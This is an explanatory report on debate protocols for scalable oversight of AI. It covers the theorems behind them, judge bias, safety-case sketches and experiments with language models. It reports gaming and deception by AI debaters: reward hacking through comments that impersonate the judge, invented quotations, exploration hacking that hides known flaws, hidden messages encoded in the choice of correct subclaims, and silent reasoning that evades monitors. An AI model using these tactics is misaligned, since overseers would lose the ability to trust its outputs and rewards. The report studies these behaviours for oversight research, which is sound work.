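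Suppose the disputed claim is that a code change keeps passwords safe. Alice can restate it as "the change protects passwords", which the judge accepts, or as "the change has no flaw that exposes passwords to thieves", which the judge rejects because it sounds alarming. Bob must give the claim a probability before he knows which wording she will use. If he says 50%, she can bet that it is too low and use the pleasant wording, or bet that it is too high and use the alarming one. If he then switches to the answer the judge will give, he contradicts himself and she gains half the stake. If he stays at 50%, she gains half of the larger stake on the judge's ruling.

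In the earlier three-level example with a ρ of 3, this trick earns her at least 1/6 of a point at the last split, more than 13 times the 1/81 she gets for a correct opening answer. The trick works equally well whether or not the passwords are safe.

Irving replied that debate is a way to speed up a much larger evaluation, in which people would judge every branch of the tree. Safety then depends on whether that full evaluation gives safe answers, even when slightly disturbed, and on whether training with debate reproduces its results. If a systematic bias would lead people to misjudge all 59,049 leaves of a tree, the full evaluation will be wrong, and so will a debate that accurately predicts its verdict. This is a reasonable way to divide the problem, but a developer whose judges are biased can't be reassured by a proof about debate.

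Irving was particularly concerned about safety research, because many organisations plan to automate it using scalable oversight and people like to believe that new safety schemes will work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that human judgement is systematically flawed on many safety research tasks, and that training an AI to win human approval leaves the errors that people are least likely to catch. It also predicts that AI-written papers will share assumptions and methods, so the problem of correlated evidence would return in any overall verdict on a new model's safety, even if people judged each paper correctly.

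Some experimental evidence about human judges also comes from *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed data from earlier, more optimistic work on simple oversight methods. It found that the human evaluators had probably done well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. These methods were much simpler than recursive debate, so the result is stronger evidence about people than about the protocols in this report's earlier theorems.

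Using a model in place of the human judge can add further errors. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this difference between human and model judges. If a simulated judge keeps a wrong judgment that a person would have corrected, it gives the debaters the wrong reward.

### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Benjamin Hilton and Irving proposed a partial remedy in UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government research organisation. They assume that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones:

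P(the human answer to x is wrong) ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from a distribution μ

The debate then gets two extra rules:

1. Bob chooses a set of questions to reject, which may make up at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ.
2. If the debate calls for a human answer to one of those questions, Bob can replace it with any answer he likes.

If Bob knows where people go wrong, he can reject those questions and supply the right answers, so a false claim does no better than it would before a perfect judge. But he can also use his rejections against a true claim. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if she has an argument that holds no matter which answers Bob chooses to change.

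A commenter pointed out that the questions relevant to any one argument may be a tiny fraction of μ. Suppose μ covers a million equally likely questions and ε is 1%. Bob can then reject 10,000 questions, enough to overturn all 99 studies in a majority vote. A wide margin makes an argument sturdy in prover-estimator debate, but it doesn't help Alice here.

It is also unclear which questions μ should cover. People may be right about 99% of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters could steer them towards unusual questions that all fall in the 1% people get wrong. Developers could instead define μ using the questions that trained debaters actually reach, which they can observe. But they would then have little reason to assume that people get 99% of those questions right.

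The same problem affects the choice of ε, since there is often no answer key to check people against. When asked how to choose it, Hilton and Irving's side of the discussion suggested two options. If developers know μ, they could compare ordinary judges with larger teams of experts who have more time. Or they could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. The second option measures how much caution is possible without stopping useful progress, which may be much less than human error requires.

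Bob's set of rejected questions is also too large to write down. The proposal therefore saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asks him whether to reject each question as it comes up. The system resets Cliff after every answer and tests him on random questions from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many. As with cross-examination in the physics debates, the saved copy must already have thought through a vast number of questions. Hilton and Irving saw no clear way to build up Cliff's answers gradually, because different branches of the tree can lead to overlapping questions.

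### Bob has to know what Alice knows

Another commenter asked Brown-Cohen and Irving what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. In the earlier ten-interval debate, she could follow the branch with the hidden factor down to the last claim. Bob would give that claim a probability of 0.999, the judge would find it false, and Alice would gain 0.999, nearly 10,000 times the reward for a correct opening answer. Noticing that she always picks the false branch wouldn't help Bob, because he has to state his probabilities before she picks.

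Irving replied that the theory assumes debaters with similar heuristics and computing power, as when both are the same model. Irving expects that Alice can't hide anything from Bob if Bob can also see her thoughts or her context. He accepted that this fails if Alice is a stronger model than Bob or a very different one.

Using the same model for both debaters doesn't guarantee that they know the same things. Suppose one debater, Alice, plants a bug that appears only for one unusual input. She knows the input because she chose it, but the other debater, Bob, might never find it by reading the finished code. If Alice wrote down her plan while reasoning, Bob could read it there.

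This is becoming less dependable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that some are weakening faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news article on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the tests could only solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

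OpenAI researchers expect this to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that better base models and some changes in architecture make models better at reasoning without written steps. Other parts of training can make models better at controlling what they write.

None of these studies tested debate, and if Bob were identical to Alice, he would also get better at silent reasoning. The problem is that Alice knows things from her own earlier choices that Bob can't work out just by being equally clever.

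In the proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob doesn't need to read Alice's reasoning, because he can consult her strategy directly. Developers might imitate this by giving Bob copies of Alice with the same context and letting him run trial debates with them. If Alice would head for the planted bug, a copy should too. This could work even if she writes nothing down, but only if the copies behave as she would in the real debate. Training would also take more compute.

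### Hidden messages in correct subclaims

Alice can usually split a claim into true subclaims in many ways, and she could use this freedom for something other than answering the question. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) describes the general problem of an AI that chooses among equally good outputs to serve a hidden goal or pass on information. In its example, an AI gives sound advice about which experiments to run but systematically leaves out problems the researchers have overlooked.

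Their analysis covers outputs in general, but it also applies to subclaims. If Alice can choose among 16 equally good splits in each round, her choice can carry 4 bits of information per round, or 40 bits over ten rounds. A thousand such debates could carry 40,000 bits. The judge would have no reason to penalise any of her choices, because every split is correct. Small errors in probabilities can also carry messages in doubly-efficient debate, but those errors can at least be measured, whereas here there may be no errors.

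One remedy is to make Alice choose at random, for example by requiring that a hash of her output (a scrambled version of it) start with a certain number of zeros. But each extra zero doubles the number of outputs she has to try on average. An AI could hide thousands of bits in a program's spacing, comments and variable names, and removing that much freedom this way would take an impossible number of attempts.

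Pfau and Irving propose a game instead:

1. Bob secretly chooses a rule that labels some outputs as bad.
2. Alice produces an output without seeing the rule. If the rule doesn't label it as bad, she wins.
3. If the rule does label it as bad, Bob wins if he can produce a similar output that scores about as well and isn't bad under his rule. Otherwise, Alice wins.

If Alice always chose the same one of 16 equally good splits, Bob could label that one as bad and win every time. If she chooses at random and he labels only one as bad, he wins one game in 16 on average. With unlimited computing power, she spreads her choices evenly over all the outputs that score well. Pfau and Irving also assume that every harmful output has a harmless one near it that scores about as well. Under these assumptions, at least half of her outputs are harmless.

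They acknowledge that half is a weak guarantee. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the game could make a harmless AI worse. Bob could label the harmless outputs as bad, which would reward Alice for producing harmful ones half the time. Pfau replied that most good outputs are harmless, so an Alice who is always harmless would already be close to the game's solution. But he doubted that the game could keep the total chance of harm low enough for settings where a single bad output would be a disaster.

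Alice can also change the meaning of a word between subclaims, as a dishonest debater did with "the iceberg" in the physics debates. Cross-examination can expose the change, but prover-estimator debate has no equivalent rule, and a judge who sees only one leaf cannot notice it.

### What debate contributes to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Marie Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, UK AISI, 2025) outlines one for an AI that does research inside an AI company. The AI works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. A separate copy of the AI answers the researchers' questions but can't run code.

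The argument has four main claims, with ε as the highest acceptable error rate:

| Claim | Main support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies | Evidence that they haven't avoided strategies that would earn more | Nobody knows how to get this evidence reliably |
| With those strategies, the AI is wrong in at most a fraction ε of cases | The debate protocol and its proof | Human error and fragile arguments |
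| The error rate stays below ε during use | Debate and further training continue during use | The AI may interfere with the training |
| Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm | Limits on what the AI can do | A few well-chosen errors may be enough |

Debate is used to support the second claim, but the proof covers only part of it. Buhl and colleagues split the claim into two parts. One part is that the AI's answers match those of the full evaluation, apart from small disturbances, and a theorem about debate can support this. The other part is that the full evaluation gives true answers even with those disturbances, which depends on the judges and on whether true answers have arguments that people can follow.

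The first claim is hard to support because a debater might deliberately avoid a winning strategy so that training doesn't reinforce it, which is called exploration hacking. For example, Bob might notice a flaw but never mention it because he doesn't want people to learn about it. One proposed test is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that the debaters had not been holding back.

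Greenblatt thought that a complete solution to exploration hacking would be almost as hard as the original problem. It would have to make an AI reveal anything it knows that people could check, even a secret password that it would never produce by chance. Buhl and colleagues were more hopeful because "is the model giving up reward?" is a better-defined question than "is the model scheming?" Greenblatt's objection is strongest if the guarantee has to cover every secret. A weaker guarantee might be enough for a system with limited abilities, but the sketch doesn't show how to get such a guarantee.

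The fourth claim sets a demanding standard for the deployment. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 decisions in one run and gets 5% of them wrong. In the safety case, the developer has to show that the AI couldn't sabotage the research even if it chose those 50 errors to do as much harm as possible. The developer also holds several debates about the final paper and uses it only if it passes them all. If a false paper had an independent 5% chance of passing each debate, it would pass three in a row only once in 8,000 times, but a paper that exploits a bias in the judge could pass every time.

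Buhl and colleagues expected good human input to be one of the hardest parts to secure. In the comments, Wei Dai worried that debaters would ask judges questions unlike any they had considered before, and that people might give confused answers or need a lot of slow philosophical thought. Irving largely agreed and suggested protocols that report uncertainty on such questions. He compared this to a judge who knows only Newtonian physics but also knows the speeds and sizes at which people have tested it. The judge could recognise that a question lies outside those limits without knowing the theory that answers it.

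This would make the system less useful, since the AI might know the better theory but be unable to use it in a debate. Irving found this acceptable unless competition made the better theory essential. Wei Dai, who had already pointed out that nobody can formally state where such philosophical theories are right, replied that decision theory, the study of rational choice, is far more confusing than the physics comparison suggests. If he is right, judges may not know when to report uncertainty.

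The sketch also applies only where a small number of errors can do little damage. If a single error could be catastrophic, correcting the AI afterwards would be too late, and the third and fourth claims fail. Buhl and colleagues suggested having the AI generate many possible actions and checking them before it acts, but they had not yet worked out a safety case for such systems.

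## Is the second debater needed?

Once Alice has split a computation into steps that a person can judge, Bob mainly has to say where she went wrong. In doubly-efficient debate, he names one entry in her record. In prover-estimator debate, he only states probabilities, and UK AISI lists bringing back counterarguments and cross-examination as an open problem. If Bob contributes so little, a checker might not need him and could, for example, examine steps at random instead. Developers would then no longer need a rival who knows what Alice knows, though Irving considers such a rival necessary for debate.

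### Why older proofs with one prover don't carry over

Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have known how one untrusted prover can convince a weak checker of any correct answer to a problem in PSPACE. The method turns logic into arithmetic. If true is 1 and false is 0, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas also give values when x is a number with no meaning in logic, such as 3.

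The extra values make errors easy to detect. Two different polynomials of degree 100 agree at no more than 100 points. If Alice states the wrong polynomial and the checker compares it with the right one at a point chosen at random from a million, her chance of escaping detection is at most 1 in 10,000. A single error changes the values at almost every point, so nobody has to show the checker where it is.

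But this only works if every step is a formula. A lawyer can say whether a contract clause is ambiguous, and a computer can store that clause as a string of 0s and 1s. But the arithmetic would also require the lawyer's answer for a string containing a 3, which doesn't represent any clause.

Debate never requires such an answer, because it ends at a real question that the judge can settle. The 2018 theorem about PSPACE therefore "relativises", meaning that it still holds if the debaters and the judge can all consult an oracle, whatever its answers are. The result about a single prover doesn't relativise, because with a random oracle there are PSPACE problems that can't be settled with only one prover.

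In June 2025, Irving argued in a post for UK AISI that results about interactive proofs are relevant to AI safety only if they relativise, meaning that they still hold when everyone can consult an oracle. This is because people can answer questions, but nobody can write human judgement down as a formula. He offered the requirement as a rule of thumb that might have exceptions, and it doesn't apply where a program can do the judging. Relativising is also not enough, because an oracle that everyone can consult doesn't represent the limits of what the AI can work out.

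### What a lone checker can't do

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that no method works for every computation if there is only one prover and the checker asks the oracle only a few questions. Their oracle is random, as if it had flipped a coin for each possible question and kept the results. For any number of steps t, some computations of about that length can't be checked reliably with far fewer than t questions to the oracle. This remains true if the checker can question Alice over many rounds, and even if Alice has limited computing power.

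Their hard example is again whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, which a single wrong answer reverses. Suppose there are a million questions. Alice picks one at random, pretends that its answer is the opposite, and otherwise acts as an honest prover would. A checker that asks 1,000 of the questions has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of asking that one. If it doesn't, it sees exactly what it would see if the answer really were the opposite and Alice's claim were true. A checker that accepts honest provers will then accept her too.

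Bob can settle this dispute with one question to the judge by naming the wrong answer.

### Spot checks on a sturdy computation

The odd-or-even computation is as fragile as possible. In *How to Avoid Debate*, published in July 2026, Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi show that one prover is enough for sturdier computations. They call a computation ε-robust if, on every input, its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. ε-robustness is defined by the share of wrong answers across the whole computation, whereas ρ-stability limits how errors grow at each split.

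If ε is 1%, Alice can reach a false result only by getting more than 1% of the answers wrong. A person who checks one answer at random then has at least a 1% chance of finding an error. With 200 checks, the chance of missing every error is at most 13%, and with 460 it is at most 1%. These figures are the same whether the computation has ten thousand questions or ten million.

Alice must not be able to change her record once she knows which answers the person will check. The simplest protocol prevents this with cryptography:

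1. Alice runs the whole computation and records every question and answer.
2. She sends the checker a hash of the record, a short fingerprint that commits her to every entry.
3. She proves that she knows a record that matches the fingerprint and leads to her result. The human answers are already in the record, so this is an ordinary computation and methods for a single prover work.
4. The checker picks 2/ε entries at random and Alice reveals them. A person answers the same questions, and Alice loses if any answer differs from hers.

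The protocol is secure as long as Alice can't find two records with the same fingerprint. Cryptographers believe that finding such a pair would take an infeasible amount of computation.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

*How to Avoid Debate* also has a version that works against an Alice with unlimited computing power. It uses a type of proof in which the checker reads only a few entries of a long document and rejects the document if it is far from every valid one. Here the checker doesn't have the document, so it has to ask Alice for the entries. A person can confirm that she has answered a question correctly, but she may have replaced the question with an easier one. For example, in a review of drug studies, the question of whether a flaw is serious might be asked only if an earlier answer found a flaw, so the checker needs the earlier answers to tell which question belongs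 there.

The protocol therefore sorts the questions into d levels. Questions on level 1 depend only on the input, those on level 2 may also depend on the answers on level 1, and so on. The checker works backwards:

1. Alice proves that her full record leads to her result, which requires her to reveal a few entries from each level.
2. She proves that the questions she revealed on level d follow from the answers on the levels below. This requires her to reveal a few more entries from those levels.
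3. She does the same for level d − 1 and continues down to level 1. The questions there follow from the input alone, so an ordinary proof is enough.

A person checks every answer that she reveals along the way.

Alice still has some freedom, because each proof shows only that *some* record close to the true one supports her, and there may be many such records. She could use one record to defend her result and another to defend a question, much as a debater in the physics experiments switched between two meanings of "the iceberg".

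To stop this, Alice has to send a checksum for each level at the start, a set of numbers calculated from the record so that two different records close to the true one never have the same checksum. If a record may differ from the true one in only one entry, two totals are enough: the sum of the entries, and the sum of each entry times its position. Two such records differ from each other in at most two entries. If they differ in one entry, their first totals differ, and if they differ in two but have the same first total, their second totals differ. Every later proof must match the checksums, so Alice has to use the same record throughout.

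Checksums get longer as the number of tolerated errors grows, but a computer can check them without taking up human time. The human work in each version is as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Version | Human answers checked | Alice's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | 1/ε | Limited |
| No fingerprint, one level of questions | 1/ε | Unlimited |
| No fingerprint, d levels of questions | d/ε | Unlimited |

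### One query to a polynomial

If the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree, the arithmetic works again, even for a computation as fragile as the odd-or-even example. Alice commits to a polynomial G that lists her questions and a polynomial F that lists the answers, so G(7) is the seventh question and F(7) is its answer. If she is honest, F(z) is the oracle's answer to G(z) for every z, including values that match no step. The checker tests this at one random z, using a single oracle query.

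Suppose there are a million questions, the oracle has degree 100, and Alice has changed one answer. Her F can then match the oracle's answers for at most 100 million values of z. If the checker picks z at random from 2<sup>128</sup> values, the chance that it misses the change is less than 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>.

However, the one query is almost never a real question, because G(z) is usually meaningless for a random z. A database operator can still answer it, since any table of data can be extended to a polynomial and the operator can work out the extra values, but a lawyer can't do the same for judgements about contracts. The result could help people check an AI's use of a database, but for human judgement it has the same limitation as the older proofs.

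### Signatures in place of an opponent

Another way to avoid both the opponent and the need for robustness is to have the oracle sign its answers. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the example of a laboratory that digitally signs each test result. Alice then proves that her record contains only signed answers and leads to her result. The checker doesn't need to repeat any tests, but has to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results.

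Signatures suit laboratories and databases better than human judges. In the other protocols, Alice can predict most of the human answers, and people check only a few. With signatures, a person must answer every question in the computation and sign each answer, so the method saves none of the human time that debate is meant to save.

In *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2026) apply both robustness and signatures to AI systems that work over long periods. Alice keeps a short proof and updates it after each step, so she doesn't have to revisit earlier work. Without signatures, the checker needs a secret key that hides which answers it will examine. If Alice could predict which ones it would examine, she could answer those correctly and lie about the rest. Goldwasser and Kalai proved that this attack rules out some public checking methods even for a simple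 majority vote.

Chiesa and colleagues also studied whether Alice can prove a claim without revealing confidential data, such as the structure of a new drug. They proved that this is impossible for some computations with an ordinary oracle, and that adding an opponent doesn't help. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can tell the judge. If only Alice knows it, her opponent and the judge may be able to work it out together from what she shows them.

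### What the opponent adds

An opponent is most useful when one error is enough to change the result. In the earlier code review, the claim that the change was correct rested on 8,000 smaller claims. If only one is false, 200 spot checks have a 2.5% chance of finding it, and an even chance takes 4,000 checks. If Bob has checked the whole record, he can name the false claim immediately.

*How to Avoid Debate* defends the robustness requirement much as Brown-Cohen and colleagues defended their limit on sensitivity to small errors. It suggests making computations robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority view. This helps against random mistakes, but Alice can choose where to put her errors. Suppose a result depends on 1,000 answers that must all be right. Alice can change the result with one wrong answer, or 0.1% of the total. If the computation asks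 each question 99 times, she needs 50 wrong answers to overturn one majority, which is about 0.05% of the 99,000 answers. The repetition therefore roughly doubles the number of spot checks required. Chen, Kalai and Xi leave open how to turn redundancy into a general theory.

Human inconsistency also affects honest provers. If people disagree with Alice's correct answers 1% of the time at random, she passes all 200 checks only 13% of the time. A practical version would have to allow some disagreement and make more checks to compensate.

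The definition of robustness is also strict because it covers every input. A majority vote fails it because the margin is narrow on some inputs. Goldwasser and Kalai use a weaker condition, that Alice would need many wrong answers to support the particular false claim she is making. But the checker still has to know, without knowing the right answers, that this condition holds. Nobody has established which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough, and *How to Avoid Debate* lists this as a subject for experiments.

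For sturdy arguments, an opponent might not reduce the human work. Suppose Alice says that all 59,049 leaves of the earlier two-out-of-three tree are true. If the top claim is false, at least one in 58 of her answers is wrong, so a human who checks about 260 random leaves has a 99% chance of finding an error. The debate protocol by Li and colleagues needs about as many human judgements.

Debate reduces Alice's work. She states only 30 subclaims in each debate, or about 7,800 in 260 debates, whereas a single prover must answer all 59,049 leaves before the spot checks begin. With 30 levels instead of ten, the tree has about 200 trillion leaves. The single prover must still answer every one, even though a false top claim would need more than a billion wrong answers.

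A single prover also needs a program that people have agreed on in advance. *How to Avoid Debate* leaves open what to do when nobody can describe the computation, as may happen when people train an AI to do something they can't do themselves. In recursive debate, Alice herself proposes how to split a claim into subclaims, and Bob can dispute the split.

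## What have experiments with language models shown?

The theorems describe debaters who play almost as well as they can. Only experiments can show whether training produces such debaters and whether real judges reward them correctly. One published experiment has trained language models to play prover-estimator debate. The other main experiments of 2026 used stronger models but much simpler debates, in which one model answers a question, another criticises the answer and a weaker model decides.

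### A direct test of prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was right and followed one path down a claim tree. At the bottom, a stronger model (gpt-5-mini or Gemini Flash 2.0) stood in for the human judge and checked the last claim several times. The majority verdict counted.

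The prover and estimator started as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Guan and Hou later tried versions with 3 and 8 billion. Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates on each claim in a batch. The estimator learned in every iteration and the prover in every fifth, so the prover received only 20 updates in 100 iterations. This schedule fits the theory, under which the estimator (Bob) should adapt faster than the prover (Alice).

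Neither model clearly learned the game. The estimator's smoothed accuracy stayed around 0.6 with no upward trend, and the gap between its probabilities and the truth fluctuated. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour stayed close to the original model's. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the first subclaim didn't represent the top claim, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The estimator put every probability near 50%, although it could read the passage. The 8-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 iterations and showed no clear improvement either.

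Guan and Hou call the failure structural rather than a result of scale. In their view, a game can reward honesty in equilibrium and still give a model no usable signal for learning to be honest. This experiment can't establish that, though they may be right. They acknowledge that their models were small, their trees were shallow and nothing in the training directly rewarded sensible splits. The prover may also not have had enough training, since it received 20 updates and a penalty for straying from the original model. Guan and Hou write in their abstract that agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but in their measurements the prover barely changed and usually lost.

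The set-up also differed from the protocol in the theorem. The estimator gave separate probabilities instead of a joint distribution, and it learned from the judge model's labels instead of the prover's bets. Guan and Hou repeated the checks at the leaves to reflect the stability requirement. This makes the final ruling less noisy, but it does not make a fragile argument higher up any more stable.

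The paper also doesn't show whether an estimator works better than an opponent who picks the branch. It describes ordinary recursive debate as a baseline, with the same tree and computing budget, but gives no accuracy figures for it. It reports a comparison only with untrained debaters, and some of the apparently perfect scores there came from debates in which the estimator failed to state a valid probability. Guan and Hou's experiment is the closest to the theory because they did split claims. But they didn't measure obfuscation, and a prover that can't produce coherent subclaims can't hide a flaw among them.

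The October protocol that Li and colleagues expect to be easier to train is also untested, since their paper is purely theoretical.

### A critic in maths training

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler game at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's reward comes from an AI judge. Alice solves a competition-style maths problem, Bob writes a critique, and the judge decides whether Alice's final answer is right. One model of roughly the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both debaters. The judge is a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and stays fixed throughout. The researchers had the right answers but used them only to measure progress, because a developer who had them wouldn't need debate.

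Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell, a pattern known as reward hacking. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and its checks became more superficial. With Bob, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

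| What determined the reward | Alice's peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, with only Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| Judge, with Bob's critique as well | 74.7% |
| The known answers | 77.3% |

Bob closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. The gain of two percentage points is modest. The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak, because on tasks without known answers, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't stop training at the right moment.

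These debates had no claim tree. The judge read the whole solution and ruled only on the final answer. This can make judging harder than in recursive debate, because a solution with a faulty step may still reach the right answer, so even when Bob points out a real flaw, the judge may have to solve the problem to know who should win. This judge could solve the problems about two-thirds of the time, much more often than a person could solve questions far beyond their ability.

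Another trial in the same paper came closer to decomposition. The researchers removed Bob and told Alice to write her solution in short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell quickly. The researchers suspect that the format took effort away from the maths. But nobody disputed individual steps, so the trial tested only whether numbered steps help a judge who reads the whole solution.

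### Judges that fall for the critic

Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a length limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues had to limit him to 150 words, and they think players will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Even when the prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions, he ended up looking for trivial faults, because the reward for winning outweighed the prompt.

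The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob responded by inventing quotations from Alice's solution and putting his accusations in capital letters. Letting Alice rebut him helped, and training with the weakened judge then brought her to nearly the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and a single critique. Alice's rebuttals were also full of capital letters and accusations, so a more civil debate doesn't explain the better verdicts.

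In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that Bob doesn't have to be honest. After training, developers keep only Alice's first answer, and Bob's job is to test that answer as hard as possible, like a lawyer who argues a case whatever the facts. The defence is reasonable as long as his tricks don't keep correct answers from being rewarded too often. They worry more about the word limit, which may also prevent him from explaining a subtle flaw.

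Debates on a claim tree might reduce this problem. Bob only has to name a branch in recursive debate and only gives numbers in prover-estimator debate, so he has little room for rhetoric in either. But Alice would still write all the subclaims and could choose wording that the judge likes. No experiment has tested whether this trade-off would be worthwhile.

Kenton and colleagues also discuss a separate training experiment in which exploitation was stronger. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on easier maths problems, again with one solution and a critic but no claim tree. The solver became more accurate, while the critic learned to win with baseless objections. In a four-turn version, the critic first called the solution correct, then rejected it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could already solve most of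 these problems, and think this is why the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (pieces of words). The rise in accuracy may therefore partly reflect the model recovering skills it already had.

A critic that knows the truth may still fail to convince the judge. In another trial, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob using the known answers as the training signal. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but improved only slowly when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. Recursive debate is meant to help in this situation by narrowing the dispute to a claim so small that the judge needs no persuading.

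### Does the critic need to learn?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the same kind of game without training any models. It used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes many answers and the one the judge scores highest counts as its move. Choosing from more answers imitates more training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker Qwen model was the main judge. The 28 questions in the main analysis were programming tasks, visual logic puzzles and proofs in the formal language Lean.

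Without a critic, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy on the programming tasks, a small-scale version of the reward hacking at Google DeepMind. Adding a critique prevented this. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs. Because longer debates use more computation, the group also tested the solver alone with an equal budget for thinking. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on Lean.

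Selecting Bob's best critiques had no measurable benefit over using ordinary ones. Debate is supposed to work through competition between two improving players, but if a fixed critic is enough, developers could avoid training a rival that learns to trick the judge.

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their early trials, training against a fixed critic worked no better than training without one, and they consider it essential for Bob to learn alongside Alice. The two results may be compatible, because picking the best of 20 solutions gives Alice few chances to find what a fixed critic overlooks, while a long training run gives her many. Arcadia Alignment also warn that their method couldn't detect a small benefit from better critiques, and that the benefit may appear only once Alice has learned to beat ordinary critiques.

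These debates didn't split claims into subclaims either, though the group wants to study protocols that reward splitting. Its current method would take far too much computation for deep trees, because every turn multiplies the number of continuations. With 50 options at each of ten turns, a single question would produce about 10<sup>17</sup> debates to judge.

### What a weak judge gains from one critique

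Many earlier experiments let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see, so debate could help just by giving the judge quotes from it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that when the judge could see everything, debate was not significantly better than asking the weak judge directly.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looked more closely at judges who see everything. One model proposes a solution, and a critic says whether it agrees and why. Both then argue for two rounds, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. The main comparison is with consultancy, where the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added more than 700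 maths problems.

The table shows the judges' macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that equally weights recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. The first model in each pair is the debater and the second is the judge.

| Task | Models | Solution only | With one-sided defence | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
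| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

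Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight rows as successes for debate over consultancy, but the choice of baseline matters. For gpt-oss on maths, full debate beats consultancy only because the one-sided defence misled the judge, and the judge did just as well with the solution alone as with full debate. Debate has a clear advantage over the bare solution in four rows, and a single critique provides nearly all of that advantage.

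In the paper's first five pairings, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising errors and the judge checked the critic's argument instead of summarising it. The smaller gpt-oss model did not meet the second condition when judging code. In a sample of its correct verdicts, it had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic but in only 16–31% with one. Elasky and colleagues treat these two conditions as a hypothesis because five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

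Even the more successful judges may have relied heavily on the critic. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, roughly the share of answers it labelled correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The questions that critics get wrong are probably harder, which explains some of the drop, but the update suggests that judges probably often just approved the critic's verdict.

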